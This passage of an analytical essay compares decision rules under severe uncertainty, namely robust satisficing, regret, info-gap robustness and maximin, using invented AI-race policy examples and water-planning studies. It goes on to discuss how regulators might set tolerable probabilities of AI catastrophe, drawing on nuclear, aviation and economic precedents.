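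The philosopher Michael Slote argues, more boldly, that people may rationally choose a satisfactory outcome even when they know they could have a better one without giving anything up. A seller could accept a good price for a house while knowing that getting a higher one would take no more effort. Robust satisficing is closest to Slote's version because the decision maker can see all the options at once. But Mogensen and Thorstad think it can avoid his conclusion by treating robustly satisfactory performance as necessary but not sufficient for a rational choice. Decision makers could then reject a policy if another does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one.

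This deals with the charge of waste, but it does not explain why a policy should earn credit for being good enough in a scenario when Starr's original domain criterion gives credit only for being best. Mogensen and Thorstad look to voting theory for an answer. They treat each probability assignment as a voter and each policy as a candidate, though scenarios work equally well as voters. Each voter names one favourite under Starr's rule, whereas robust satisficing lets them support every acceptable candidate, as in approval voting. The candidate with the most votes wins in both systems.

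When people vote for a single favourite, similar options can split the vote and let a less popular one win. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60 per cent of voters favour a combined carbon tax and subsidy and 40 per cent favour a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If two versions of the combined policy then replace it, one with a more generous subsidy, the 60 per cent split evenly between them. The tax wins with 40 per cent against 30 for each version, even though most voters still want a combined policy. Under approval voting, most people who accept one version would presumably accept the other, so the two versions would not split the vote.

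Policy analysts have particular reason to worry about this because the number of options they list is partly arbitrary. They could list pacing as one policy or as three, with pauses of six, nine and twelve months. Under Starr's rule, listing it as three might make racing the winning option.

Mogensen and Thorstad make the requirement precise using a condition from the economist Amartya Sen. An option that wins from a long list must also win from any shorter version of that list that still includes it. Approval voting meets this condition as long as voters' standards do not depend on who else is standing. A fixed threshold, such as a maximum risk of 2 per cent, therefore meets it too. A limit on regret does not, because a policy's regret depends on the best policy available.

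The invented comparison shows how this can happen. With a regret limit of 20, partial pacing passes in three scenarios, while racing and full pacing pass in two each. A complete halt to development, if added as an option, would score 20 if systems prove easy to control, 20 if a rival races anyway and 85 if systems prove hard to control. It would pass only in the hard case, so it could not win. But it would raise the best score in that case from 60 to 85, and partial pacing, which scores 40 there, would no longer pass. Partial pacing would then tie with racing at two scenarios each, even though neither option's scores had changed. With a fixed floor of 50, full pacing wins with or without the halt.

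Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended the use of regret in 2003, arguing that decision makers do not want their choices to look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think the distortion caused by losing options should matter much more. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nobody could still prevent it, though it would then involve no regret.

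The voting argument is a good reason to prefer a fixed floor to a limit on regret or to Starr's rule. It is no reason to prefer a floor to expected value, since a policy's expected value does not depend on the other policies on the list either. Mogensen and Thorstad think the greatest obstacle is that a voting method without a threshold may be better than approval voting. The analogy also does not solve the problem of weights, because splitting one voter into three gives that voter three votes, even though splitting one candidate into three does no harm under approval voting.

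### What a floor leaves out

A pass-or-fail test ignores how large each success or failure is. In an invented example, a government tests two policies against a risk ceiling of 2 per cent in 100 scenarios.

| | Policy E | Policy F |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe in most scenarios | 1.9 per cent in 99 | 0.5 per cent in 97 |
| Probability of catastrophe in the rest | 80 per cent in 1 | 2.1 per cent in 3 |
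| Share of scenarios that meet the ceiling | 99 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Average probability of catastrophe | 2.68 per cent | 0.55 per cent |

E ranks above F under the domain criterion, although E's average risk is nearly five times as high. The count scores F's narrow misses the same as E's near-certain disaster, and it doesn't reflect how much safer F is almost everywhere else. Both the count and the average use equal weights.

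Some problems have a natural dividing line. The main example in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2016) is an animal looking for food. If it loses more than a critical amount of energy, it dies before it can feed again, so the chance of staying within that limit matters more than the average result. A risk ceiling is usually a line that somebody chose, since nothing changes abruptly between a risk of 1.9 per cent and one of 2.1 per cent.

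An obvious fix is to add a second ceiling of, say, 10 per cent. Requiring policies to meet both ceilings would change nothing, since any risk below 2 per cent is also below 10. The analyst could instead award one point for each ceiling a policy meets in each scenario, but E would still win, by 198 points to 197. F moves ahead only if meeting the 10 per cent ceiling is worth more than twice as much as meeting the 2 per cent one, so somebody has to judge how much worse a severe failure is. As analysts add more ceilings and weights, the points become a detailed scale of value, and adding them up over equally weighted scenarios amounts to maximising expected utility.

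A stricter version requires policies to meet the 10 per cent ceiling in every scenario and ranks those that do by how often they meet the 2 per cent ceiling. This excludes E without weighting the two ceilings. However, a single far-fetched scenario could exclude all the policies.

The government could also treat robust satisficing as a necessary condition. It could admit every policy that meets the 2 per cent ceiling in at least 95 of the 100 scenarios, then choose the one with the lowest worst-case risk. E and F would both qualify, and the government would choose F, because its worst case is 2.1 per cent and E's is 80 per cent. But if the government required 98 scenarios, F would not qualify and it would choose E. The second criterion helps only if the first has not already excluded the better policy. Analysts should therefore report each policy's worst result and how far it exceeds the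 ceiling when it misses, alongside the number of scenarios in which it meets the ceiling. A minister who saw the 80 per cent figure would probably reject E even without a formal rule.

### Is info-gap analysis an old rule under a new name?

Info-gap users measure a distance instead of counting scenarios, so they don't need to weight the scenarios. But Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, objects that their method is a version of maximin and that it examines only cases near an estimate that may be badly wrong.

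Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule for uncertain decisions in the 1940s by adapting game theory. The decision maker moves first, and an imaginary opponent called Nature responds with the worst possible state of the world. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, illustrates the rule with envelopes of money. One holds either 201 or 202 dollars, and another could hold anything from 2 dollars to 500 million. Someone following maximin takes the first envelope because its worst case is better. Sniedovich calls the rule extremely conservative.

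Ben-Haim had presented info-gap theory as radically different from existing theories of decision. On Sniedovich's reading, he denied that it was maximin because an info-gap model has no worst case. In a short proof, Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, shows that it is a maximin model all the same. The decision maker chooses both a policy and a distance h from the best estimate, and Nature then chooses any error within that distance. The payoff is:

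- h, if the policy meets the floor
- minus infinity, if it does not

Nature will breach the floor whenever an error within distance h allows it, so the decision maker does best with the largest h at which no such error exists. This h is the policy's info-gap robustness. In the earlier invented case, policy B carries a risk of 2 + 1.5u per cent, where u measures how many more hazards the safety tests miss than expected, and the ceiling is 5 per cent. If the decision maker chooses an h of 2, the worst risk is exactly 5 per cent and the payoff is 2. At an h of 2.1, Nature can raise the risk to 5.15 per cent and the payoff becomes minus infinity, so the best payoff is 2, which is B's robustness.

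Ben-Haim accepts that a modeller can always represent a robust satisficing choice as a worst-case choice, and vice versa. He argues that the two rules still differ for the person deciding. Someone minimising the worst case has to say how large the error could be, while a robust satisficer has to say what result they need. He thinks people under severe uncertainty may know more about what they need than about how large the error could be.

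The two rules can lead to different choices even when their users agree on how large the error could be. Suppose u could be as high as 1. Policy A's risk could then reach 5 per cent and policy B's 3.5 per cent, so someone who minimises the worst case chooses B. A robust satisficer with a ceiling of 2 per cent still chooses A.

This example is compatible with Sniedovich's proof because he applies maximin to a payoff with the floor built into it, while the person who chooses B applies maximin directly to the risk. The proof refutes the claim that info-gap theory is radically new, but info-gap theory and ordinary worst-case analysis can still lead to different choices.

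### How far can a poor estimate take the analyst?

Sniedovich's objection to the starting estimate is more important for AI policy. Info-gap robustness depends only on the distance from the estimate to the nearest failure. Under severe uncertainty, the true value may lie much further away, where a policy's performance doesn't affect its rank. Sniedovich concludes that the method does not deal with severe uncertainty at all. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, he equates info-gap robustness with the radius of stability, an established measure of how far a value can move before a system stops meeting its requirements.

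With a ceiling of 5 per cent, B is twice as robust as A, whatever the largest possible error is. If u could reach 100 instead of 3, B would meet the ceiling over only 2 per cent of the range and A over 1 per cent. B would still rank higher, but calling it "robust" would give a false sense of safety.

Sniedovich rejects the common defence that analysts have to start with the best estimate they have. He argues on his website, in *Voodoo Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, that an analysis based on a poor estimate cannot promise reliable results. The defence does work for modest uses of the method, such as showing an AI developer that its plan fails if tests miss 25 per cent more hazards than expected. But to rank policies by how much error each can tolerate, the developer needs some reason to think that small errors are more likely than large ones.

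Hayes, Barry and colleagues made a similar criticism in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory* (2013). They found that users of the theory added ad hoc judgements of plausibility, contrary to its core premise. They asked future users to explain why the method should give insight into their particular problem, instead of just claiming that it handles severe uncertainty. Sniedovich reproduces these passages in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013).

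### When greater robustness means a greater chance of success

Ben-Haim has tried to supply such a reason with a set of theorems. He says robustness is a proxy for the probability of success when the more robust of two policies is always more likely to meet the floor. If this holds, decision makers can improve their chances by choosing the more robust one, even if they don't know the probabilities.

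In the simplest case, results steadily worsen as a single uncertain number, u, rises, and the choice of policy affects neither the probabilities of u nor the info-gap sets around its estimate. Policies A and B can meet these conditions. With a ceiling of 5 per cent, A succeeds if u is at most 1 and B succeeds if u is at most 2. Any u that is at most 1 is also at most 2, so B is at least as likely to succeed as A whatever the probabilities are, even if the original estimate was very poor. This answers Sniedovich for problems of this form.

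Ben-Haim acknowledges that greater robustness does not always make success more likely, and cites work by Davidovitch showing that any theorem linking the two needs very strict conditions. One is that results must change in a single direction, and Policy C does not meet it because of its emergency brake. If u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 3, C is more likely to meet its ceiling than B is to meet the 5 per cent ceiling, although B is twenty times as robust.

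Policies can also change the probabilities. Suppose slowing down under B allows a less careful rival to release systems with more hidden hazards. The probability that u stays below 1 under A might then be 80 per cent, while the probability that it stays below 2 under B is only 70 per cent. B is more robust but less likely to succeed. In a race, one side's policy usually affects what its rivals do, so this problem is probably common.

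Ben-Haim's general theorem covers such cases with a condition called coherence. It requires the policy more likely to stay within its breaking point to have the larger margin between that point and the edge of its info-gap set. He proves that, when results only rise or only fall as one uncertain number increases, coherence is necessary and sufficient for robustness to be a proxy for the probability of success. But checking coherence means knowing which policy is more likely to succeed, and robustness was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

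He offers a more practical approach for cases where the errors, once rescaled, have the same probability distribution under every policy. An analyst might rescale them by subtracting the average error under each policy and dividing by the typical spread under that policy. If the info-gap sets use the same rescaling, robustness is again a proxy for success. The analyst does not need to know the shape of the distribution, but this rescaling does require the average and spread under each policy. Developers of a new kind of AI system may have no reliable figures for either.

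Ben-Haim also suggests that competition could select for suitable info-gap sets. Animals or firms that happen to use coherent ones would survive more often, even if they never knew why. This is plausible for foraging or investment, where many competitors make similar choices repeatedly. A global catastrophe from AI would not provide repeated trials to learn from, so analysts would have to justify their sets before the decision.

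## How much does the advice change when the floor moves?

An analyst can change the advice without changing any facts, either by choosing another measure of robustness or by moving the floor. Researchers in water, flood and climate planning have compared several measures by ranking the same plans with each one. Their main comparisons either use no floor or hold it fixed, so they show more about the choice of measure than the choice of floor.

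### Rankings under different measures

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, used ten measures to rank plans for three places: 72 for the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, 19 for controlling the level of Lake Como in Italy, and 11 for flood protection on the Waas, an invented river modelled on part of the Rhine delta. The number of scenarios ranged from 28 for Lake Como to 3,000 for the Waas.

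For any two measures, they calculated the share of pairs of plans that both measures put in the same order. A share of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and 0 per cent means one reverses the other. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs. The table gives the percentages for five of the 45 combinations of measures.

| Measures compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, flood damage | Waas, casualties |
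|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest regret and 90th-percentile regret | 97 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 96 |
| Average result and largest regret | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Worst result and average result | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Worst result and best result | 49 | 49 | 68 | 95 | 82 |
| Average result and peakedness | 9 | 45 | 24 | 40 | 47 |

The two regret measures were almost interchangeable. More surprisingly, ranking plans by their average result, with every scenario counted equally, gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their largest regret. Peakedness disagreed with the average, which is understandable because it describes how a plan's results bunch together rather than how good they are.

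The plans and scenarios mattered as well as the measures. Ranking by worst result agreed closely with ranking by average result everywhere except Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, meaning supply fell short of demand every year. Ranking by worst result tied all these plans, while ranking by average could still separate them.

None of the ten measures has a floor. McPhail and colleagues describe the satisficing form of the domain criterion but leave it out of these comparisons, and they exclude info-gap robustness because it tests only conditions near a best estimate. They observe that the domain criterion can represent any attitude to risk, depending on the floor, and that a very demanding floor represents strong risk aversion. For policies A and B, however, the stricter ceiling favoured the more fragile policy.

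### Comparisons that include a floor

*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) compared two regret measures with two satisficing measures for water planning in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina. According to McPhail and colleagues, the choice of measure could significantly affect which plan ranked first, although the two regret measures tended to agree.

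*Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) lists three requirements stated by the water utilities: reliability above 99 per cent, restrictions on water use in fewer than 20 per cent of years, and a worst-case cost below 5 per cent. Of the measures compared, only the satisficing measure that combined several requirements selected a plan that met all three. This result is partly built into the test, since a measure that rewards plans for meeting requirements is likely to find one that does. It doesn't show that the requirements were the right ones, but it does show that a utility could use a respectable measure of robustness and still choose a plan that fails its own requirements.

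Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016) compared two measures under the same floor in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*. They planned 50 years of water supply for part of Sussex in southern England, using 288 combinations of future supply and demand. To set the floor, they ran the existing system through the previous 50 years of river flows, which produced 20 days of shortage with a combined deficit of 388 million litres. Multiplying the share of days with a shortage by that volume gives a score of 0.425. They made this the worst acceptable score for any future plan because customers had found the service acceptable over that period. There is no comparable record for setting an acceptable probability of catastrophe from AI.

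One measure of robustness was the share of the 288 scenarios in which a plan met this limit. The other was a version of info-gap analysis, which began at a scenario of medium severity and spread to neighbouring scenarios, both milder and harsher, until every route ended in failure. The info-gap plans cost more at every level of robustness. They regularly included a large new reservoir early in the period, while the cheaper plans started by reusing treated waste water and added other sources later.

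Much of the extra cost came from the order in which the info-gap search reached the scenarios. A plan could fail in a scenario ranked as fairly mild because the drought arrived before the new supplies were ready, yet pass in a harsher one where the drought came later. The search could stop at the milder scenario and never reach the harsher one where the plan passed, much as info-gap analysis did not count policy C's emergency brake. Starting the search from a milder or harsher scenario made little difference to the most robust plans, so at least in this case, the choice of best estimate mattered less than critics of info-gap analysis might expect.

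The two sets of plans differed in how they were produced as well as in the measure used. A search algorithm built and improved plans for the scenario count, while the info-gap analysis chose from 28,000 plans that a program had assembled at random. Roach and colleagues think this had little effect on the results, but the algorithm found some plans that were not among the 28,000.

### A climate study and its list of policies

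The list of policies may explain more of a climate result from July 2026. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 models from published accounts of economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They calculated the best path of emission cuts under each model, then tested each path under every model.

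Rennels and colleagues calculated that the paths with the smallest maximum regret and the smallest average regret both end net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. The path that maximises average welfare across the models reaches net zero nearly thirty years later. They attribute the faster cuts to the shift from maximising expected welfare to avoiding regret.

Their formula suggests that this cannot be the whole explanation. Regret compares a path with the best welfare available under each model, and that benchmark is the same for every path. With equal weights, average regret and average welfare must therefore rank any fixed list of paths in the same order, which fits the close agreement between average results and regret in the water and flood studies. Rennels and colleagues calculated the slower path separately and did not include it among the 100 candidates, so the gap between it and the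 path with the smallest average regret must come from the list of candidates.

Rennels and colleagues warn that satisficing measures may alter the rankings more than switching between regret measures did. They did not test any.

### Moving the floor by itself

To isolate the effect of the floor, an analyst has to change only the floor and keep the measure, the policies and the scenarios the same. Roach and colleagues expected the target level of performance to influence their results heavily, but they used 0.425 throughout and left other targets to later work. Doss-Gollin's dike example changes only the floor, and raising it turned a win into a tie, but a teaching example can't show how often this happens in practice.

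The temperatures in the climate study allow a rough test. Under the path with the smallest maximum regret, expected peak warming ranged from 1.8 to 2.6°C, depending on the model. This path would therefore meet a ceiling of 2.7°C under all 100 models and a ceiling of 1.7°C under none. No other path kept expected peak warming below 1.8°C under any model. A ceiling of 1.5°C, the more ambitious goal of the Paris Agreement, would give all 100 paths a score of zero, so the analyst could not rank them.

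### Three AI policies and three pairs of floors

An invented example shows how the floor can change the advice in an AI race. A country that is ahead of its rival has three policies to choose from:

- **Racing.** The country develops AI at full speed.
- **Safer racing.** It races but spends part of its lead on safety work.
- **Joint pacing.** Both countries slow down under an agreement, and the leader gives up more of its lead.

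The analyst scores each policy by the probability of catastrophe and the country's lead over its rival. The six scenarios run from mild to harsh, and a negative lead means the country has fallen behind.

| Policy and outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: risk (per cent) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Racing: lead (months) | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Safer racing: risk (per cent) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
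| Safer racing: lead (months) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Joint pacing: risk (per cent) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Joint pacing: lead (months) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

A policy passes in a scenario only if it meets both the risk ceiling and the gap floor. Suppose the country accepts a risk of up to 10 per cent and wants a lead of at least four months. Racing keeps a long enough lead in all six scenarios but exceeds the risk ceiling in the last two, so it passes in four. Joint pacing stays within the risk ceiling in all six but keeps a long enough lead only in the first, so it passes in one. The next table gives the number of passes under these limits and two other pairs.

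| Floors | Racing | Safer racing | Joint pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at most 10 per cent, lead at least 4 months | **4** | 3 | 1 |
| Risk at most 5 per cent, lead at least 3 months | 2 | **4** | 2 |
| Risk at most 5 per cent, lead at least 0 months | 2 | 4 | **5** |

Each pair of floors has a different winner, although the policies, scenarios and scores are the same. Three officials could accept every number in the first table and still receive three different recommendations if they set different floors. An analyst could chart the winner for every possible pair of floors, but somebody would still have to choose which pair to use.

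Both floors change between the first two rows, but changing one at a time shows the effect of each. If the country lowers the risk ceiling from 10 to 5 per cent and still wants a four-month lead, racing passes in two scenarios, safer racing in three and joint pacing in one. That change alone is enough to make safer racing the new winner. If the country instead keeps the ceiling at 10 per cent and accepts a three-month lead, racing and safer racing tie at four scenarios each.

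Only the gap floor changes between the second and third rows. Safer racing still wins, by four scenarios to three, if the country asks for a two-month lead. It ties with joint pacing at one month and loses at zero. An official who wants a three-month lead and one who wants two months would therefore get the same advice, but one who would accept parity would get different advice.

Small errors in a score also matter when the score is close to a floor. Joint pacing wins in the third row partly because it passes in the fifth scenario, with a risk of exactly 5 per cent and a lead of zero. If the risk there were 5.1 per cent, joint pacing would drop to four passes and tie with safer racing. No analyst could estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe to a tenth of a percentage point. An error of the same size in the sixth scenario, where joint pacing fails by a wide margin, would not change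 the result.

The country could try to avoid these arguments by using a measure without floors, such as each policy's worst result. Joint pacing would then win on risk, because its worst figure is 9 per cent, against 11 for safer racing and 15 for racing. Racing would win on the lead, because it never leaves the country less than four months ahead. The country would still have to make a value judgement about how much lead to give up for a lower risk.

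### When the floor matters little

The floor has much less influence when one policy is better than another in every scenario. Suppose the country also considers careless racing, which in every scenario carries one percentage point more risk than racing and gives a lead one month shorter. Racing meets both floors in every scenario where careless racing does, so no choice of floors can rank careless racing above racing, though some would produce a tie.

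The same is true of the original three policies if only one outcome counts. In all six scenarios, joint pacing has the lowest risk and racing has the longest lead, so no risk ceiling alone can put another policy ahead of joint pacing, and no gap floor alone can make racing lose. The winner changes in the example because the country cares about both outcomes and each policy trades some of one for more of the other.

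McPhail and colleagues claim more broadly that if one plan does better than another in every scenario, it ranks higher whichever measure the analyst uses. This is true of averages, worst results and regret. With a scenario count, the better plan can tie but cannot lose. The claim is less reliable for measures that reward consistency, because improving a plan's best result makes its results less consistent. McPhail and colleagues note that a measure combining the average with the variance does not always rise when results get better.

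When only one outcome counts, a policy can do at least as well as another wherever the floor is set, without being better in every scenario. Suppose that across the same three scenarios, policy G has a catastrophe probability of 1, 4 and 6 per cent, and policy H has 7, 2 and 5 per cent. H is less risky in two of them, but the analyst is only counting passes, so it doesn't matter which scenario each figure belongs to. From lowest to highest, G's figures are 1, 4 and 6, and H's are 2, 5 and 7. G has the lower figure at each position, so it passes in at least as many scenarios as H under any ceiling on catastrophe probability. This check doesn't work if analysts sort risk and lead separately, because a policy has to meet both floors in the same scenario.

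If neither policy passes this check, the result can depend on the floor even when risk is the only outcome, as it did for policies A and B.

### Floors that every policy fails or passes

If the country sets a risk ceiling of 0.1 per cent, all three policies fail in every scenario, because the lowest risk anywhere in the example is 0.5 per cent. The method then does not rank them, even though in the harshest scenario racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and joint pacing 9 per cent. Very loose floors also leave the policies unranked. With a ceiling of 15 per cent and a permitted lag of two months, all three pass in every scenario.

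A score of zero for every policy can still be useful if it leads people to look for better ones. Reed and Herman found that utilities in North Carolina could not meet their goals with their existing approach of restricting water use unless they added water transfers and financial tools such as savings and insurance. If a country insists on a ceiling of 0.1 per cent and cannot find a policy that meets it, it could still rank the existing policies by how far they exceed it.

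## How could a tolerable probability of catastrophe be chosen?

If two governments both promise to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent, but one means each year and the other means over ten years, the first accepts nearly ten times as much risk over the decade. Nobody can judge whether a figure is reasonable without knowing the period it covers.

### What a risk ceiling has to cover

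A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 9.6 per cent over ten years, because the chance of getting through all ten safely is 0.99^10, or 90.4 per cent. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observe that aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI they consider twelve months, which would match companies' yearly planning. But a group using an AI model to develop a biological weapon might need several years, and a limit covering only the first twelve months would miss the harm.

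The people setting a ceiling also have to decide whose activity it covers. If five developers each run an independent 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe each year, their combined risk is 4.9 per cent a year (1 − 0.99⁵) and 39.5 per cent over ten years. To keep the combined risk for the decade to 1 per cent, each developer would have to stay below about 0.02 per cent a year, or one in 5,000. The combined risk would be lower if the developers' risks had a common cause. Five developers who all depend on the same faulty safety technique, for example, might fail together or not at all, and their combined risk would then be close to 1 per cent a year.

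"Catastrophe" could mean an event that kills a thousand people or one that kills everybody. Regulators in other industries often set several limits, each pairing a number of deaths with a frequency. The right limit also depends on how many hazards it covers. Koessler and colleagues describe US rules for rocket launches that once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three later replaced them, which left the overall limit about the same. By the same logic, a limit that covers only AI-assisted biological attacks should be lower than one that covers every kind of AI catastrophe.

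Setting a tolerable probability also requires deciding which harms to attribute to the model. Koessler and colleagues would count harm only if it would not have happened without the model, and perhaps only if it was direct. That would include an attack planned with the model's help but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. US nuclear regulators can consider only the people within a set distance of a power station, but an AI company has customers everywhere, so its risk limit may have to cover the whole world.

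A ceiling can apply to the total risk or only to the risk that AI adds. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer added risk. They would measure it in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. For dangers that only AI creates, such as losing control of an AI system, the added risk and the total are the same.

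Developers disagree about the starting point for measuring how much risk a model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Oxford, found that they variously compare models with human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. When the starting point keeps moving, risk can build up without anyone noticing. If a company allows each model to add 0.2 percentage points of annual risk compared with the last one, ten releases could raise the annual risk by 2 points even though every model passed. If the starting point includes the models competitors are expected to release, each company can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects from others.

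### From a risk ceiling to a capability test

Koessler and colleagues use the term "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, so a risk ceiling is one kind of risk threshold. AI companies have mostly relied on capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. Developers can test for an ability much more reliably than estimate a risk. But the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself, so a capability threshold set without a risk estimate may be far too strict or too loose.

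They propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Somebody first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then identify how a model could cause harm, work out what level of capability would push the risk past that limit, and choose safeguards that would bring it back down. The company tests its models against the resulting capability threshold.

Suppose, for example, that ten groups try to make a biological weapon each year, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent. If the ceiling on what a new model may add to that chance is half a percentage point, the developer has to act once the model raises each group's chance to about 0.15 per cent, a 50 per cent increase. If 20 groups are trying, the same ceiling allows each group's chance to rise by only about 25 per cent. No test of the model can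 show how many groups are trying. Governments may have intelligence about the number, while companies know more about what their models can do.

Setting the maximum acceptable risk before anyone estimates the actual risk makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one stage of an attack. They still consider risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions and capability thresholds to be the main basis for them.

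Researchers have since worked mainly on estimating the risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Murray and co-workers that breaks an attack into a sequence of events, estimates each one without AI, and uses test scores to estimate how much a model would change it. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. The framework makes the link between capability and harm more explicit, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies still rely on capability thresholds and often leave out safety margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls one company's wording vague and asks it to state the maximum risk it accepts, ideally as a probability and a severity.

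### Precedents from nuclear power and aviation

Other industries already publish such numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite a 1988 US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the UK's nuclear regulator, which treats an annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

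The nuclear figures apply to AI more directly than they might seem to. A system that killed everybody would kill each individual, so any limit on a person's risk of death is also a limit on the risk of extinction. Under the UK's upper limit of one in 10,000 a year, an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent would be a hundred times too high.

Precedents give much less guidance about events that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues report a survey of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. The UK accepted a frequency of one in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances, while Switzerland accepted one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter. Extending either figure to extinction produces numbers that nobody could check. If the British limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing all 8 billion people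 would be roughly one in 8 trillion a year.

It is also unclear how much authority the precedents have. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, so even though many use one in a million a year as a limit on individual risk, they may not have reached it independently. Some looked at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. But a driver chooses to drive and gets the benefit, while most people exposed to a risk from AI have no say in it.

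The most serious objection to borrowing a limit from another industry is that AI might bring benefits on a scale that no existing industry offers, so the limit could be much too strict. US nuclear regulators had a closer comparison in coal, which produces the same electricity as nuclear power. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators may have to weigh AI's costs and benefits directly. The maritime industry has tried this, using company revenue to estimate how much benefit society should receive for each death it risks. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

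### Weighing growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has done the weighing with standard economic models. In the simpler model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, people can run an advanced AI for as long as they like. Consumption grows by 10 per cent a year while it runs, but each year also carries a risk of human extinction. They should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the lives it puts at risk, which happens when:

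v(c) = g ÷ δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v(c) is now about 6. It rises as people get richer. If the annual risk is 1 per cent, g ÷ δ is 10, and people should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent, g ÷ δ is 5, which is already below v(c), so they should never start. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

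How long people should run the AI depends on their risk aversion, which Jones writes as γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If the annual extinction risk is 1 per cent and γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If γ is 3, the acceptable risk falls to 2 per cent.

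In Jones's second model, people face the risk once, when they adopt AI, instead of every year. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction, in per cent, at which adopting AI is better than never adopting it.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, lives twice as long |
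|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 |

When γ, the level of risk aversion, is 2, unlimited consumption is worth a risk of only 7.1 per cent. A year at today's US consumption then gives 6 units of wellbeing, and no amount of wealth can raise this above 7. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14 per cent. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, once Jones discounts the future, so the acceptable risk is half as large.

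If a government adopted these cutoffs as risk ceilings, the choice of γ could reverse its policy. In the earlier invented example, info-gap analysis favoured policy A, which relies heavily on automated tests, under any achievable ceiling below 2.6 per cent, and the slower policy B above that. With 10 per cent growth and no change in life expectancy, a γ of 3 gives a ceiling of 1.9 per cent, which favours A, while a γ of 2 gives 4.9 per cent, which favours B. Economists routinely use both values, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle which one applies to a gamble with everybody's life. The main weakness of the cost-benefit approach is that it depends on γ, which is itself a judgement about how much extra wealth is worth.

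People would also disagree about the ceiling even if they shared the same γ, though a single ceiling would have to apply to all of them. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to gamble. In his simpler model, with γ at 2 and an annual risk of 1 per cent, a person with half the average US consumption would accept a total risk of about 11 per cent, while a person with twice the average would accept none.

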